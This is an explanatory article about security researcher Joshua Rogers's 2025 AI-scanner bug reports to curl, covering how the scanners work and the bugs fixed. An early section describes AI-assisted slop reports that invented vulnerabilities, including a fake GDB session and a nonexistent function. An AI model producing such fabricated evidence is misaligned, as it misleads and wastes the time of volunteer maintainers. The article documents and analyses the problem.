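# Joshua Rogers's AI-assisted bug reports to curl in 2025

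## What did Rogers report to curl, and how did the project respond?

In September 2025 the Australian security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the developers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over networks, a list of more than 200 suspected errors in their code. Rogers had made the list with commercial scanners that use a large language model to check source code for errors, mainly one called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes. The technology press covered the story largely because Daniel Stenberg, curl's Swedish founder and lead developer, was pleased with the result after complaining publicly for nearly two years about worthless vulnerability reports written with AI.

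### The project and the people

Curl grew out of httpget, a small program begun in late 1996. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg wrote that curl had almost 180,000 non-blank lines of C by October 2025. That is about 637,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. The code supports 28 URL schemes (the prefixes, such as "https" and "ftp", that select a protocol) and has run on over 100 operating systems. Phones, vehicles, games consoles and online services contain copies of it. Stenberg put the number of copies at up to 30 billion in a conference talk that Brockmeier (2026) covered in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

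Rogers had worked in cybersecurity for 15 years, some of them at Opera Software in Poland, according to *AI slop?*, an article for which the Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen interviewed him. In 2025 he worked for a cryptocurrency company that was considering an AI tool to help with its code reviews. He told Josh Bressers, host of the podcast *Open Source Security*, that he tried several scanners on free trials and ran them on open-source software he used himself.

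A bug is any error in code or its documentation, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit to cause harm. For each vulnerability it confirms, the curl project publishes an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue of the same name. Most of what Rogers sent concerned bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The earlier trouble with AI concerned reports of supposed vulnerabilities, which generally take priority over a maintainer's other work and which, at the time, could also earn money. Since 2019, curl had run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities, with rewards ranging from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

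### The slop problem up to summer 2025

An AI slop report is a report, written with AI, of a vulnerability that does not exist. Curl received an early one in autumn 2023, the day before it was to disclose a serious vulnerability. A user wrongly claimed that the code changes for that vulnerability had already leaked online. As Stenberg recounted in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, the report combined details of older security issues into a fictitious new one, and its sender volunteered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had helped find it.

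Later reports were harder to dismiss. In May 2025 someone used HackerOne, the platform curl used for vulnerability reports, to announce a "novel exploit" in curl 8.13.0 that supposedly worked through "stream dependency cycles" in HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web traffic. The reporter described the test environment and included a proof of concept (code meant to trigger the flaw) and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting running programs. But the function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Stenberg told his audience in 2026 that he had been inexperienced with such reports and had "wasted far too much time" on this one. Brockmeier also relates Stenberg's explanation for the flood of reports. Asking a chatbot for a security problem takes almost no effort, the chatbot will supply one and make it sound dreadful on request,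 and the top bounty gives people a reason to label everything critical.

That same month Stenberg announced two measures. Everyone who reported a security problem through HackerOne would have to declare whether they had used AI, and the project would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop. In the announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". Neither measure worked well, because people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and a banned user could open a new account the next day.

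In July, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl was receiving about two vulnerability reports a week, though eight had arrived in the previous week. About 20% of the reports submitted so far that year were AI slop, and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on every report, each spending between half an hour and three hours, so a single report could take from one and a half to twelve hours of work. Stenberg worked on curl full time and could spare the time, but some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for the project.

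These percentages leave about three quarters of the submissions in neither group. Some of these were what Stenberg called "human slop", poor reports that nobody could immediately attribute to AI, though he often suspected its use. So AI had worsened a general problem of bad reports, and its share may well be higher than 20%. Stenberg estimated that roughly one report in six had described a real flaw in the past.

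### August: the first valid report

The first apparent exception to Stenberg's statement of May came on 11 August 2025 from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to search software for unknown vulnerabilities. The team reported a flaw in how curl handled cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store with a client. An unencrypted site should not be able to replace a cookie that an encrypted site with the same host name has marked as secure. A mistake in how curl compared cookie paths made it read past the end of a block of memory. The program could then crash or, depending on the contents of the neighbouring memory, let the unencrypted site overwrite the cookie. An attacker could not control that memory, and curl's advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), rated the severity as low. The project released the fix on 10 September.

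Before he could disclose any details of the discovery, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 17, 2025*, his weekly email newsletter, wrote that it had followed more than thirty false alarms in a row and that he thought an AI had been involved. The day before he sent that email, he had given a keynote in Bonn titled "AI slop attacks on the curl project". He remained cautious about how much credit the AI deserved. Curl's developers could not tell how Google had divided the work between people and machine, and he later wrote that the whole exchange had "felt very human".

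Curl was also a target that month in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The teams' AI systems had to find, without human help, vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The organisers promised Stenberg a list of anything else the teams had found, but he was still waiting for it in October.

### September: Rogers's reports and the unreviewed list

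Rogers knew Stenberg's views on AI reports and told Elektroniktidningen that they had made him hesitate. He could see the bugs in the code, but he feared that if he was wrong, however small the chance, he would end up in the "hall of shame", Stenberg's public list of slop reports, which had 21 entries in July. Later, in *Retrospective*, Rogers called testing the scanners on curl a "calculated decision" and credited it with part of the attention his work received. The two accounts are compatible, because curl's reputation for exposing bad AI reports made sending one risky but also meant that the project's approval would carry weight.

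Rogers's first report, which reached curl on 16 September, identified a possible memory overflow in the code for logging in to FTP servers with Kerberos, an authentication system. The error was real, but no attacker could have reached it because a second bug had already broken the feature. Curl issued no CVE, and Stenberg announced in *Bye bye Kerberos FTP* that the project would delete the code instead of repairing it.

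Rogers sent more reports. At this stage he was checking the scanner's suspected problems himself and submitting those he believed were real, along with proposed fixes. He told Bressers that after about 15 reports, Stenberg emailed to ask where they were coming from. They concerned unrelated parts of the program, some of which Stenberg had not touched in years, and Rogers supposes this made it fairly clear that no human was simply reading through the code. Rogers explained that he was testing scanners. Stenberg then asked for all the results, unreviewed, and offered to decide himself which problems were real and which deserved a fix.

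Stenberg's published version is shorter and does not mention a request. It says that Rogers contacted the project and "graciously forwarded us a huge list". Rogers gave the fuller account to both Elektroniktidningen and Bressers, and nothing in Stenberg's contradicts it. The request matters because sending a volunteer project hundreds of unchecked machine findings unasked is much like what curl had begun to ban people for. Rogers had first sent a run of reports that he had checked, and Stenberg, who would have to read the rest, then asked for them. The arrangement was also practical, since Stenberg knew curl's code far better than Rogers, who admitted that he sometimes could not understand a scanner's description of a problem in unfamiliar code.

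The list surprised curl's developers because so many other tools had already checked the code. They routinely run several static analysers, which look for errors in source code without executing it, and fix everything those tools report. Stenberg and fellow developer Stefan Eissing worked through the new list in a couple of days. They kept it private in case some of the entries turned out to be vulnerabilities, but publicly labelled the resulting fixes "Reported in Joshua's sarif data". SARIF is a standard file format for the output of static analysers.

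On 21 September Stenberg described the list on the social network Mastodon. He had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to go through. He called the findings "mostly smaller bugs, but still bugs", thought one or two might be security flaws, and summed them up as "actually truly awesome". Willison quotes the post in full in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*.

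Two days later, Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI system for analysing code, reported a vulnerability that curl's team confirmed. It affected SFTP transfers in copies of curl built with the wolfSSH library. Curl's *CVE-2025-10966* (2025) records that the project dropped support for that library in the release of 5 November. Curl typically received two or three security reports a week, so another was not unusual, but Stenberg now saw a pattern. Three separate parties had used AI to find real errors in curl within six weeks. Big Sleep's and Fort's discoveries became CVEs, but the Kerberos flaw, which began the most productive of the three exchanges, did not.

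### October: publicity and Stenberg's verdict

The Mastodon post drew wide attention only when readers of the forum Hacker News found it, around the start of October. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 3, 2025*, Tom Claburn of The Register, a technology news site, noticed the discussion, asked him for a comment and published an article. Elektroniktidningen then published its interviews, with the figure of 50 bugs in the headline. Willison searched curl's code repository for the public labels and counted 49 completed pull requests (proposed code changes). Stenberg wrote of "about 50" separate fixes from the first list. He wrote that the rest were some false positives (findings that turn out not to be problems) and many minor points that the developers disputed or thought not worth the effort. None of the 50 bugs was critical, according to Elektroniktidningen. Rogers,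 meanwhile, had begun to send further lists.

Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the quality of some findings had overwhelmed him, and he called a good tool and a competent user "a powerful combination". In his blog post of 10 October, he wrote that AI code scanners seemed to him the next step in a series of improvements he had seen over his career. Compilers became better at warning of mistakes in the early 2000s, and then static analysers found more. In the mid-2010s, fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many generated inputs, exposed problems that nobody had suspected.

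In the same post, Stenberg called the tools an evolution rather than a revolution, partly because of scale. Outsiders had been startled to hear of 22 bugs, then 70, then 100, but curl normally fixes several hundred between releases. Halfway through the autumn cycle it had already fixed over 230, from all sources, and Stenberg expected a record, though not a breathtaking one. The tools also hadn't changed how the project wrote its code. He allowed that he might be speaking too early and that they could still become a revolution.

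The findings had not made Stenberg a general enthusiast for AI. He still used none in his own programming apart from small experiments, and he had found GitHub Copilot's automatic code reviews "mostly underwhelming" compared with what Rogers and Fort had sent. He also thought it an open question whether open-source projects should use systems that consume so much energy and learn from other people's work. His good opinion of Rogers's reports was consistent with what he had written in January 2024, when slop was still fairly new to him. He suspected then that adding even a tiny, intelligent human check would make the results of such tools much better.

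Stenberg told his newsletter's readers that by mid-October the project had access to ZeroPath and was discussing with Rogers and Fort how to make such tools part of its regular work. Slop reports kept arriving, and in the week ending 25 October curl's developers added two more to the public list that Rogers had been afraid of joining.

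## How did Rogers find the bugs?

Rogers found the bugs with commercial scanners he was trying out. "I didn't make these tools, I'm just using them," he told Bressers. His own contribution was to compare the scanners, write a short instruction that got the best one to look for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and check the findings in his early reports before sending them.

### The search for a scanner

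Rogers calls AI code scanners "AI SASTs", after the industry's abbreviation for static application security testing. In 2025 they were hard to find. In his review of the products, *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers (2025) complained that Google searches had turned up little except blog posts, academic papers, hobby projects and older products that did not do what he wanted. He found some startups through discussions on Reddit, and a friend found others on Crunchbase, a database of companies.

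Rogers and a colleague began with Almanax, which was good at spotting malicious code in JavaScript packages. A second product did better, and ZeroPath, the last one he found, was "way better" still. All of them were cheap. Rogers told Bressers that scanning 25 repositories would cost about $200 a month. Bressers replied that traditional static analysers often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

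### How an AI code scanner works

The vendors keep the details private, so Rogers had to infer much of the process from what the products displayed. In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, a conference talk with the same title as the review, he presented his outline under the heading "How They Work.. Maybe". For ZeroPath, the outline can be compared with *How ZeroPath Works* (Karger, 2024), a technical description by one of the company's founders, which covers most of the same steps. The company has since changed the product and now labels the text historical.

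The scanner first copies and indexes the code. Rogers guessed that indexing meant turning pieces of code into numerical vectors so that the model could retrieve them by meaning. He also thought that the scanner built an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the code's functions, statements and variables. Karger confirms that it builds the tree but does not mention vectors. ZeroPath then uses the tree to derive a call graph, a map of which functions call which others.

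At about this point, some scanners also try to work out what the program is for, because the same behaviour can be a vulnerability in one program and the purpose of another. Most websites should not let visitors make the server connect to any address they choose, but Squid, a proxy server, exists to make such connections for its users. Rogers told Bressers that a scanner had reported this as a flaw anyway. According to Karger, ZeroPath's AI agents identify each application in a repository and record details such as its technology and login procedure, which later steps use to discard irrelevant findings.

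The scanner then has to select code to examine. Rogers considered this the hardest part of the design, since nobody can simply give a model a few hundred thousand lines of code and ask for the vulnerabilities. One method is to run permissive traditional rules that flag far too much, and have the model sort the results. In *Flaw And Order*, a talk about combining the two techniques, Kosman (2025) reports that CodeQL, a rule-based analyser, flagged 929 possible issues in curl. At Kosman's allowance of three minutes each, a person would need more than 46 hours to check them. Another method is to ask the model about one function or file at a time, and whether it contains a potential vulnerability. Rogers wrote that some products used permissive rules, and he concluded from ZeroPath's detailed output that it also used the second method.

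On Hacker News, a sceptical reader, alganet, suspected in *Comment by alganet* that the products used AI only to sort what fixed rules had flagged, which would mean the AI could not find anything the rules missed. A co-founder of ZeroPath replied that the company used no traditional static analysers and that AI had both found and sorted the issues in Rogers's review. Corgea's chief executive gave a similar answer for "the majority" of its scanning. Karger also writes that ZeroPath works without rules or rule engines. However, ZeroPath (2024), an earlier version of Karger's description, listed "a large set of static rules" among the product's methods. The company may well have dropped them before Rogers's tests, but outsiders cannot inspect the software. The bugs support the company's account to some extent, because several were contradictions between a comment and the code beneath it, which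 a fixed rule would be unlikely to catch.

Once the scanner has a suspicious piece of code, it follows the data from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation where that data could do harm. According to Karger, the model identifies both points and traces the path between them through the call graph, taking account of any checks along the way. Errors in a program's logic often have no such path, so ZeroPath's agents look for them by devising possible attacks, exploring several lines of reasoning and ranking the outcomes. Rogers saw no sign that any of the scanners could access the internet, so any knowledge of the official protocol standards they used presumably came from the model's training.

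The last stage is meant to remove false positives and duplicates. A finding may be a false positive because other code guards against the problem, the program never reaches the faulty line, or the model invented it. ZeroPath gives each class of vulnerability to a specialised agent, which looks for anything that would block an attack and passes on only the findings it rates as practical to exploit. The scanner also assigns each finding a severity. Karger does not describe how ZeroPath removes duplicates, and Rogers found it weak at this.

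Rogers's outline therefore seems about right for ZeroPath, apart from the uncertainty over rules. *Context vs custom rules*, from ZeroPath's 2026 documentation, lists phases in much the same order. The outline's accuracy for ZeroPath matters more than its accuracy for the other products, because Rogers estimated that ZeroPath found about 98% of the bugs he reported and curl fixed.

### The comparison of products

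Rogers tested five products in three steps. He started with sample code containing 14 types of known flaws, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. He then scanned a collection of malicious JavaScript packages, and finally scanned real projects, most of them open source. The table gives the results from his review.

| Product | Planted flaws found | Malicious code found | Results on real projects |
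|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | practically 100% | some, without a deliberate test | hundreds of real bugs and vulnerabilities |
| Corgea | 80% | about 30% | major findings across several files, but about 50% false positives overall |
| Almanax | 85% | about 15% | very few findings |
| Gecko and Amplify | almost none | none | almost none |

Almanax found slightly more of the planted flaws than Corgea, but Rogers ranked it third because it did well only when a vulnerability lay within a single file. Its 15% figure for malicious code may be a mistake, because Rogers recommended Almanax for catching such code in the same review, and in his slides he named it as the only product whose malicious code detection worked. He later gained access to a sixth product, DryRun, and placed it second or third. At the time, DryRun could scan only proposed changes, not a whole repository like curl's.

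These results come from one tester, and Rogers did not publish the sample code, the number of samples or the number of runs behind each percentage. The 14 types came mostly from web applications, since JavaScript was his main interest at the time. None was a buffer overflow or a similar memory error, the classic danger in a C program such as curl, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a product would perform on such programs. On real projects he could count what a scanner found but not what it missed. Testing an old version of a program with known bugs would not have solved this problem, he pointed out, because a scanner might recognise a published CVE.

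ZeroPath's findings in real software are better evidence for the tool. Rogers reported hundreds of genuine bugs and vulnerabilities in around 20 well-known open-source projects. More than 200 were in Squid, where he had found about 50 a few years earlier through manual review and fuzzing. In sudo, which lets users of Unix-like systems run commands with an administrator's rights, his reports led to 36 fixes in late 2025, by ZeroPath's count. The security company Qualys later rediscovered one of these flaws and used it as one step in a published attack. Rogers also told Bressers about a critical flaw in open-source code from Opera, where Rogers used to work. He and the rest of Opera's security team had looked at that code before and missed the flaw.

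### Rogers's routine

Rogers's routine began with two identical scans of the whole repository. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a second scan can find bugs that the first missed. Rogers regarded this variation as an advantage and compared the scanners to an erratic but inventive human auditor. Results were ready about an hour after an upload. Even a very large program yielded at most 200 to 250 findings, so he could look at every one. However, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, noted diminishing returns from further ZeroPath scans of curl.

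For the third scan, Rogers added his own instruction. Several of the products accept rules in plain English, and the one that worked best for him amounted to "find all bugs, even if they're not vulnerabilities". In the full text, which was five short paragraphs long, he asked for security flaws and also for other bugs likely to cause crashes, severe malfunctions or instability. He told the scanner to trace variables through the code, work out what the programmer had meant to do, and report a bug wherever "the intent disagrees with the actual code written".

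This instruction mattered for curl because vendors design these scanners to find vulnerabilities, and most of curl's bugs were not exploitable. A final stage that keeps only exploitable findings would discard them. According to ZeroPath's *Custom rules*, also from the documentation, a finding made under a user's own rule can be valid even if it is not exploitable. The page describes the product in 2026, but Rogers had already written in 2025 that the scanners could find other bugs "when prompted". ZeroPath's standard categories also suit websites better than a C library, since they include price manipulation in online shops and missing access checks. Rogers did not say how many of the curl findings depended on his rule, though he credited it with many of the critical findings across his projects.

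ZeroPath advises its users to write one specific policy per rule and warns that vague rules produce noise, but Rogers put everything into one broad rule. He also told the scanner it could ignore minor issues, but Stenberg still received mostly small bugs. Corgea has a button that rewrites a user's rule in more detail. When Rogers tried it on his text, the new version covered mismatches between intent and code only if they could cause a vulnerability or a critical malfunction. That restriction would have excluded many of the bugs curl fixed.

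After the scans, Rogers triaged the findings, which means he checked which were real and which deserved a fix. He often found ZeroPath's descriptions too long to follow, particularly for code he did not know, so he pasted the description and the relevant source files into ChatGPT and asked whether the bug was real. If ChatGPT needed more context, he had it list search commands, ran them on the code himself and gave it the results. For some findings he also had it write a small program to trigger the bug. He said that this cut his triage time drastically, but he did not report how often ChatGPT was wrong. A second language model may well repeat the first one's mistakes. Rogers also read the code himself, and he told Bressers that every patch had needed some reworking before he sent it.

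ZeroPath (2025) counted 20 pull requests that Rogers opened for curl in this way. After Stenberg asked for the unreviewed list, curl's developers took over the triage.

### Where the tools failed

ZeroPath handled C macros badly. A macro is shorthand that the compiler replaces with other code before translating the program, and Rogers traced many false positives to macros that the scanner had misread. It probably misread them because it reads source code without compiling it. Stenberg observed that the tool also relied so heavily on comments that an outdated one could make it report a bug in correct code. Instructing the tool to compare code with the programmer's intent probably makes this mistake more common.

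ZeroPath also listed the same problem several times, both within and across scans, so Rogers's repeated scans gave him more duplicates to sort out. Severity ratings were erratic across the products. Some rated flaws that Rogers considered critical as low, while reading a single byte too far could get the top rating. Rogers ignored the ratings and reviewed everything, but a volunteer with an hour a week could not do that and would have little help in deciding where to start.

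The patches that the scanners proposed tended to fix the immediate symptom and leave the underlying cause in place, so Rogers used them mainly to understand what a finding was about. AI tools still had this weakness in May 2026, when Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that they could often supply a patch but that it was usually not a complete fix.

The scanners' clearest miss was an endless loop in image-size, a JavaScript package that reads the dimensions of image files and had 14.5 million downloads a week. Some image formats consist of blocks that each contain their own length. The package adds that length to its current position to reach the next block, so if a file gives the length as zero, the position never changes and the program loops forever. Rogers had found this bug by hand and reported it in April 2025 with a fix, which the maintainers had not adopted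 when he wrote his review. None of the scanners found it, even after he wrote a detailed rule about endless loops, with examples, although ZeroPath had detected an endless loop in curl's Kerberos code without such a rule.

Rogers told Bressers that the scan also missed vulnerabilities in a program that a friend of a friend had written in an old style of C from the 1990s. The scan reported none, but Rogers and his friend could see some once they had looked hard enough.

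## What were the bugs, and why had other tools missed them?

In many of the bugs, curl's code contradicted something else, such as a comment beside it, a protocol's official standard, or the rules of a library it calls. Others were in code that almost nobody runs. The bugs described below were fixed in version 8.17.0, released on 5 November, and Stenberg (2025), in *[RELEASE] curl 8.17.0*, lists each fix. Conventional tools had missed the bugs partly because they had never examined much of the code, and partly because some of the faulty lines were valid C.

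### Comments that contradicted the code

SASL is a framework that lets a client, such as a mail program, and a server agree on a login method. If one method fails, curl can retry with a simpler one. An older code change, curl's *imap/pop3/smtp*, introduced this fallback for the three main mail protocols. To avoid choosing the failed method again, curl has to remove it from its list of available methods. The comment above the line that did this reads "Remove the offending mechanism from the supported list", but the line used the wrong operation.

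The list is a row of bits, one for each method, in which 1 means available and 0 means unavailable. In curl's source code, the rightmost bit stands for LOGIN, the next for PLAIN and the third from the right for CRAM-MD5, so 110 means CRAM-MD5 and PLAIN are available but LOGIN is not. Suppose CRAM-MD5, which is represented by 100, has just failed. The faulty line combined 110 and 100 using XOR, an operation that flips the chosen bit, so a 1 becomes 0 but a 0 becomes 1.

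| | CRAM-MD5 is on the list | CRAM-MD5 is already off the list |
|---|---|---|
| List before | 110 | 010 |
| Bit to remove | 100 | 100 |
| Result with XOR | 010 (removed) | 110 (put back) |
| Correct result | 010 | 010 |

ZeroPath wrote that the line "does the opposite of removing" the method, but that is true only if the bit is already 0. Curl normally picks a method from the list, so the bit would be 1 and the line would work. Rogers instead described a failure to disable methods that the server advertised but curl did not support. The line alone doesn't seem to explain that, because an advertised method's bit is 1 and XOR would clear it. Neither described a login that went wrong. The code was still unsafe, and the developers replaced XOR with an operation that always sets the bit to 0.

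The function `Curl_resolv`, which looks up the network address for a host name, had correct code but an incorrect comment. The caller supplies a location in memory where the function writes the result. According to the comment, the caller could omit this location, but the function always wrote a result, so omitting the location would have crashed the program.

The scanner correctly detected that the comment and the code disagreed, but it reported this as an error in the code. Curl's developers decided that the location had never been optional and corrected the comment. The correction didn't change how the program ran, but the old comment could have misled later programmers. The case also illustrates Stenberg's warning about the tool's trust in comments, since someone who knew the code had to decide whether the code or the comment was wrong.

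### Departures from protocol standards

Rogers found this group "the coolest", because he doubted that any human reviewer would read the standard for every protocol that curl supports.

When a program connects to a mail server over SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, the server replies with a list of keywords for the features it supports. The keyword STARTTLS means the two sides can switch to an encrypted connection. As Rogers explains, the standard lets servers write these keywords in any mix of upper and lower case, and requires clients to recognise them all. Curl recognised only capitals. If a server sent "starttls", curl behaved as though the server offered no encryption, and could then send the message unencrypted unless the user had told it to insist on encryption.

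Curl made the same mistake with IMAP, a protocol for reading mail, and the developers fixed both by making the comparison ignore case. The release announcement lists the same fix for POP3, an older protocol for collecting mail. In curl's issue tracker, the IMAP fix comes about 500 entries after the SMTP fix, and the POP3 fix nearly 200 entries after that. Apparently, no one immediately checked the other protocols for the same error after finding the first one.

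TFTP is a simple protocol that transfers a file in numbered packets. Anyone who can reach the client's computer can send it a packet, so the client has to check where each one came from. At the start of a transfer, the server picks a port, a number that distinguishes this exchange from others on the same machine. The standard requires the client to reject packets from any other port, but curl didn't check. Whenever a packet arrived, curl recorded its sender as the server and sent the next reply there.

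An attacker on the same network, or on the route to the server, could exploit this by sending a packet with the next expected number before the real one arrived. Curl would save the packet's contents as part of the file and continue the transfer with the attacker. The corrected code stores the first address the server uses and keeps to it for the whole transfer.

The Telnet bug looks similar but was probably harmless. Telnet, an early protocol for controlling a remote computer by text, carries commands and ordinary data over the same connection. A byte with the value 255 (0xFF in hexadecimal) marks the start of a command, so a client must send that byte twice to include it as data. While setting up a session, curl may send the server the user's terminal type, display location and environment variables. It copied these values into its messages without doubling any 255 they contained, so the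 server would have treated that byte as the start of a command. This could have cut the message short or disrupted the session.

The code for ordinary data, also in curl's *telnet.c*, does double the 255 byte. For the three settings, the developers chose to refuse any value containing one, because they could not think of a legitimate reason to send it.

However, curl had already dealt with much the same problem in 2023. The low-severity vulnerability *CVE-2023-27533* concerned applications that let their users supply Telnet settings, and so might unwittingly let them send commands to the server. The patch for it, *telnet* (Stenberg, 2023), restricted the settings to ASCII, a character set whose codes stop at 127. The file corrected after Rogers's report still contains this restriction, which would presumably have kept out a 255 before it reached the faulty lines. Stenberg and Rogers do not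 mention the restriction when describing the bug. The finding was right about the function it described, and the extra check is a reasonable precaution, but the fact that curl fixed the bug does not prove that it could have caused harm in practice.

### Library rules and rarely used code

A program that obtains a block of memory has to release it after use. If it doesn't, the block stays occupied until the program ends, which programmers call a memory leak. A library may also allocate memory that the program calling it has to release.

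Curl broke such a rule in its code for GSSAPI, a standard interface to authentication systems such as Kerberos. During a login, curl has the GSSAPI library unpack a message from the server, and the library puts the contents in a new block of memory. The contents should be exactly four bytes long. If they were not, curl returned an error before reaching the code that releases the block. A malicious server could send bad messages repeatedly, using up a little more memory each time. The fix releases the block before returning the error.

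Stenberg wrote that this leak had been in plain sight for over a decade. Curl's tests routinely check for leaks, but a test can reveal one only if it runs the exact steps that cause it, and normal logins never follow those steps. According to Rogers, the scans found leaks in nearly every part of curl, as well as a few places where the code released memory with the wrong function. One of ZeroPath's examples involves `FreeContextBuffer`, a Windows function meant to free memory that Windows's security functions have allocated.

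Some bugs in rarely used code had more visible effects. If a user resumed an interrupted upload over SFTP, curl could leave an incomplete file on the server without reporting an error. When curl was built with the encryption library rustls, a valid file caused an error if its size was a multiple of 256 bytes. The code that checked whether an HTTP/3 connection had been idle too long mixed milliseconds with nanoseconds, which are a million times shorter.

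The most dangerous mistake was in the Kerberos FTP code. Rogers called it an out-of-bounds read in his review of the scanners, but a buffer overflow in his later post. A read beyond the end of a buffer can reveal data or crash the program, while a write can also replace other data and may let an attacker take control. The original report evidently concerned a write. Vulners' *curl*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the report's title as "int overflow in krb5_read_data() leads to (possible) massive `recv()` write". Stenberg likewise wrote of a "possible stack based buffer overflow", the stack being the area of memory where functions keep their temporary data. The two are easy to confuse here because the function reads data from the network and writes it into memory. According to the report, AI had created the proof of concept but not the report.

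The error came from how the server announces the amount of data it is about to send. The data arrives in blocks, each preceded by its length as a 32-bit number, according to curl's *FTP-KRB double-free* (2019), an advisory about an earlier vulnerability in this feature. In 2022, CentOS's patch *0016 curl 7.76.1 CVE 2022 32208.patch* added a check for lengths above a maximum. The new report described how a length could get past such a check, probably in the following way.

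An unsigned 32-bit number can be as large as 4,294,967,295. C's usual integer type also represents negative numbers, so on most systems its maximum is 2,147,483,647, and larger values wrap around. A length of 4,294,967,295 becomes −1, which is below any maximum and passes the check. The code then calls `recv()`, which copies incoming data into memory, with that length. The length given to `recv()` can't be negative, so the −1 becomes an enormous number again, and the server can send far more data than the buffer holds.

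Stenberg had introduced this error himself in May 2024, in the same change as the endless loop that kept attackers from reaching it. Curl had no tests for the feature, and nobody had complained in more than a year of releases. The day after the report arrived, Stenberg (2025) cited the lack of complaints in *drop support for Kerberos5 FTP*, his proposal on curl's mailing list to remove the feature. Curl then dropped it after 18 years.

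### Why the usual tools had missed them

Curl's developers compile the code with the strictest warnings on. They also run the static analysers scan-build, clang-tidy, CodeSonar, Coverity and CodeQL, and use OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Stenberg thought one of the main reasons ZeroPath still found so much was that it had checked code "barely any other analyzers have investigated".

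Conventional analysers generally need a working build, and they check only the code that the compiler processes for that build. Curl has too many possible builds to analyse them all. Whoever builds it chooses among several libraries for encryption, SSH and other functions, and parts of the code are specific to one operating system. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices would allow more than a million different builds.

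ZeroPath reads the source files without building anything, so it can examine the code for every library and operating system in one scan. This is also why it has the trouble with macros that Rogers noticed. Stenberg added that such tools can also take parts of the outside libraries into account and find errors where curl's code interacts with theirs. The announcement of version 8.17.0 lists many fixes in optional code, including the parts for Windows's security functions, rustls and OpenLDAP. It does not credit each fix to a reporter, so it is unclear how many of them came from Rogers.

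Fuzzing tests only the code that its generated inputs reach. To expose the Kerberos overflow, a fuzzer would have had to get through the preceding login and past the endless loop. A fuzzer also needs a symptom to detect, usually a crash or a memory error, and a TFTP transfer that an attacker had taken over could finish without either.

Better coverage alone would not have caught the bugs that depend on a protocol's rules. A case-sensitive comparison is ordinary C and often correct. To catch the SMTP bug with a fixed rule, somebody would have had to write a rule for SMTP's keywords, and then more rules for the many requirements of every other protocol. The SASL line was also valid C, and only the comment showed that the programmer had intended something else.

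Rogers compared traditional analysers to spell-checkers, which look for a list of errors, and AI code scanners to grammar checkers, which use context. He noted the irony that language models also match patterns, although theirs come from close to the whole internet. Stenberg wrote that the new tools seemed to "connect the dots better".

### Could a traditional analyser have found any of them?

ZeroPath went further than Stenberg or Rogers, concluding in its article about curl that a traditional scanner would never detect any of the findings it described, because they were all logic flaws. This is plausible for the SASL, SMTP and TFTP bugs. But the article also lists kinds of mistakes that traditional analysers have long looked for, including dozens of memory leaks, memory released with the wrong function, and an error message that the code used before setting it.

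The GSSAPI leak is a textbook memory leak, in which the function allocates memory and returns early without releasing it. An analyser would need to know which GSSAPI functions allocate and release the memory, but a programmer could write that rule once and apply it to every program that uses the library. Stenberg's description of the findings as a whole also contradicts the company's claim. He said they seemed "quite similar in nature" to what code analysers usually report, and he named mixed-up variables, confused return codes, small leaks and risky conversions between number types.

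A traditional tool may have flagged some of the bugs in a list as long as the one Kosman got from CodeQL, and developers don't have to fix warnings that a stricter setting hides. The older tools were still useful. Version 8.17.0 fixes two problems that CodeQL found in curl's example programs, and the announcement links two more fixes to OSS-Fuzz reports.

Elsewhere in its article, ZeroPath makes the more modest claim that no other scanner had found these bugs in curl before. That fits Stenberg's account, since his team fixed whatever its tools reported. But it doesn't show whether the older analysers were incapable of finding the leaks or had never been run on that code. To find out, someone would have to run those analysers on the builds that contained the leaks.

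## How reliable were the reports, and did later experience bear them out?

Curl's developers fixed about a quarter of the problems on Rogers's first list, but judged only about a fifth of ZeroPath's findings to be wrong. Most of the others were minor or disputed. In 2026 other AI tools found many more bugs in curl, including vulnerabilities that were already in the code when Rogers scanned it.

### Findings and fixes

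The published totals range from 50 to more than 600 because they count different things at different times.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 200 | findings on the first list | Stenberg |
| by 10 October 2025 | about 50 | separate fixes from the first list | Stenberg |
| by 10 October 2025 | 47 and 158 | findings on the second and third lists | Stenberg |
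| October 2025 | around 150 | fixes for bugs that ZeroPath found | Rogers |
| 21 October 2025 | nearly 170 | the same, by the company's count | ZeroPath |
| late 2025 | over 600 | all ZeroPath findings in curl | Stenberg |

Rogers's three lists contain just over 400 findings. The other 200 or so presumably came from later scans, since curl had access to the scanner by mid-October. ZeroPath's count of fixes is slightly inconsistent. The company claims 170 valid reports in its headline, but in the article it mentions 20 pull requests from Rogers and around 130 further patches, a total of 150. The lower number may be older, because the work was still going on. Rogers expected the total to reach about 200 within a couple of weeks.

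A later estimate from curl supports these counts. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI tools, mainly ZeroPath, Aisle and OpenAI's Codex Security, had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. If ZeroPath accounted for 150 to 170 of them, that was at least half.

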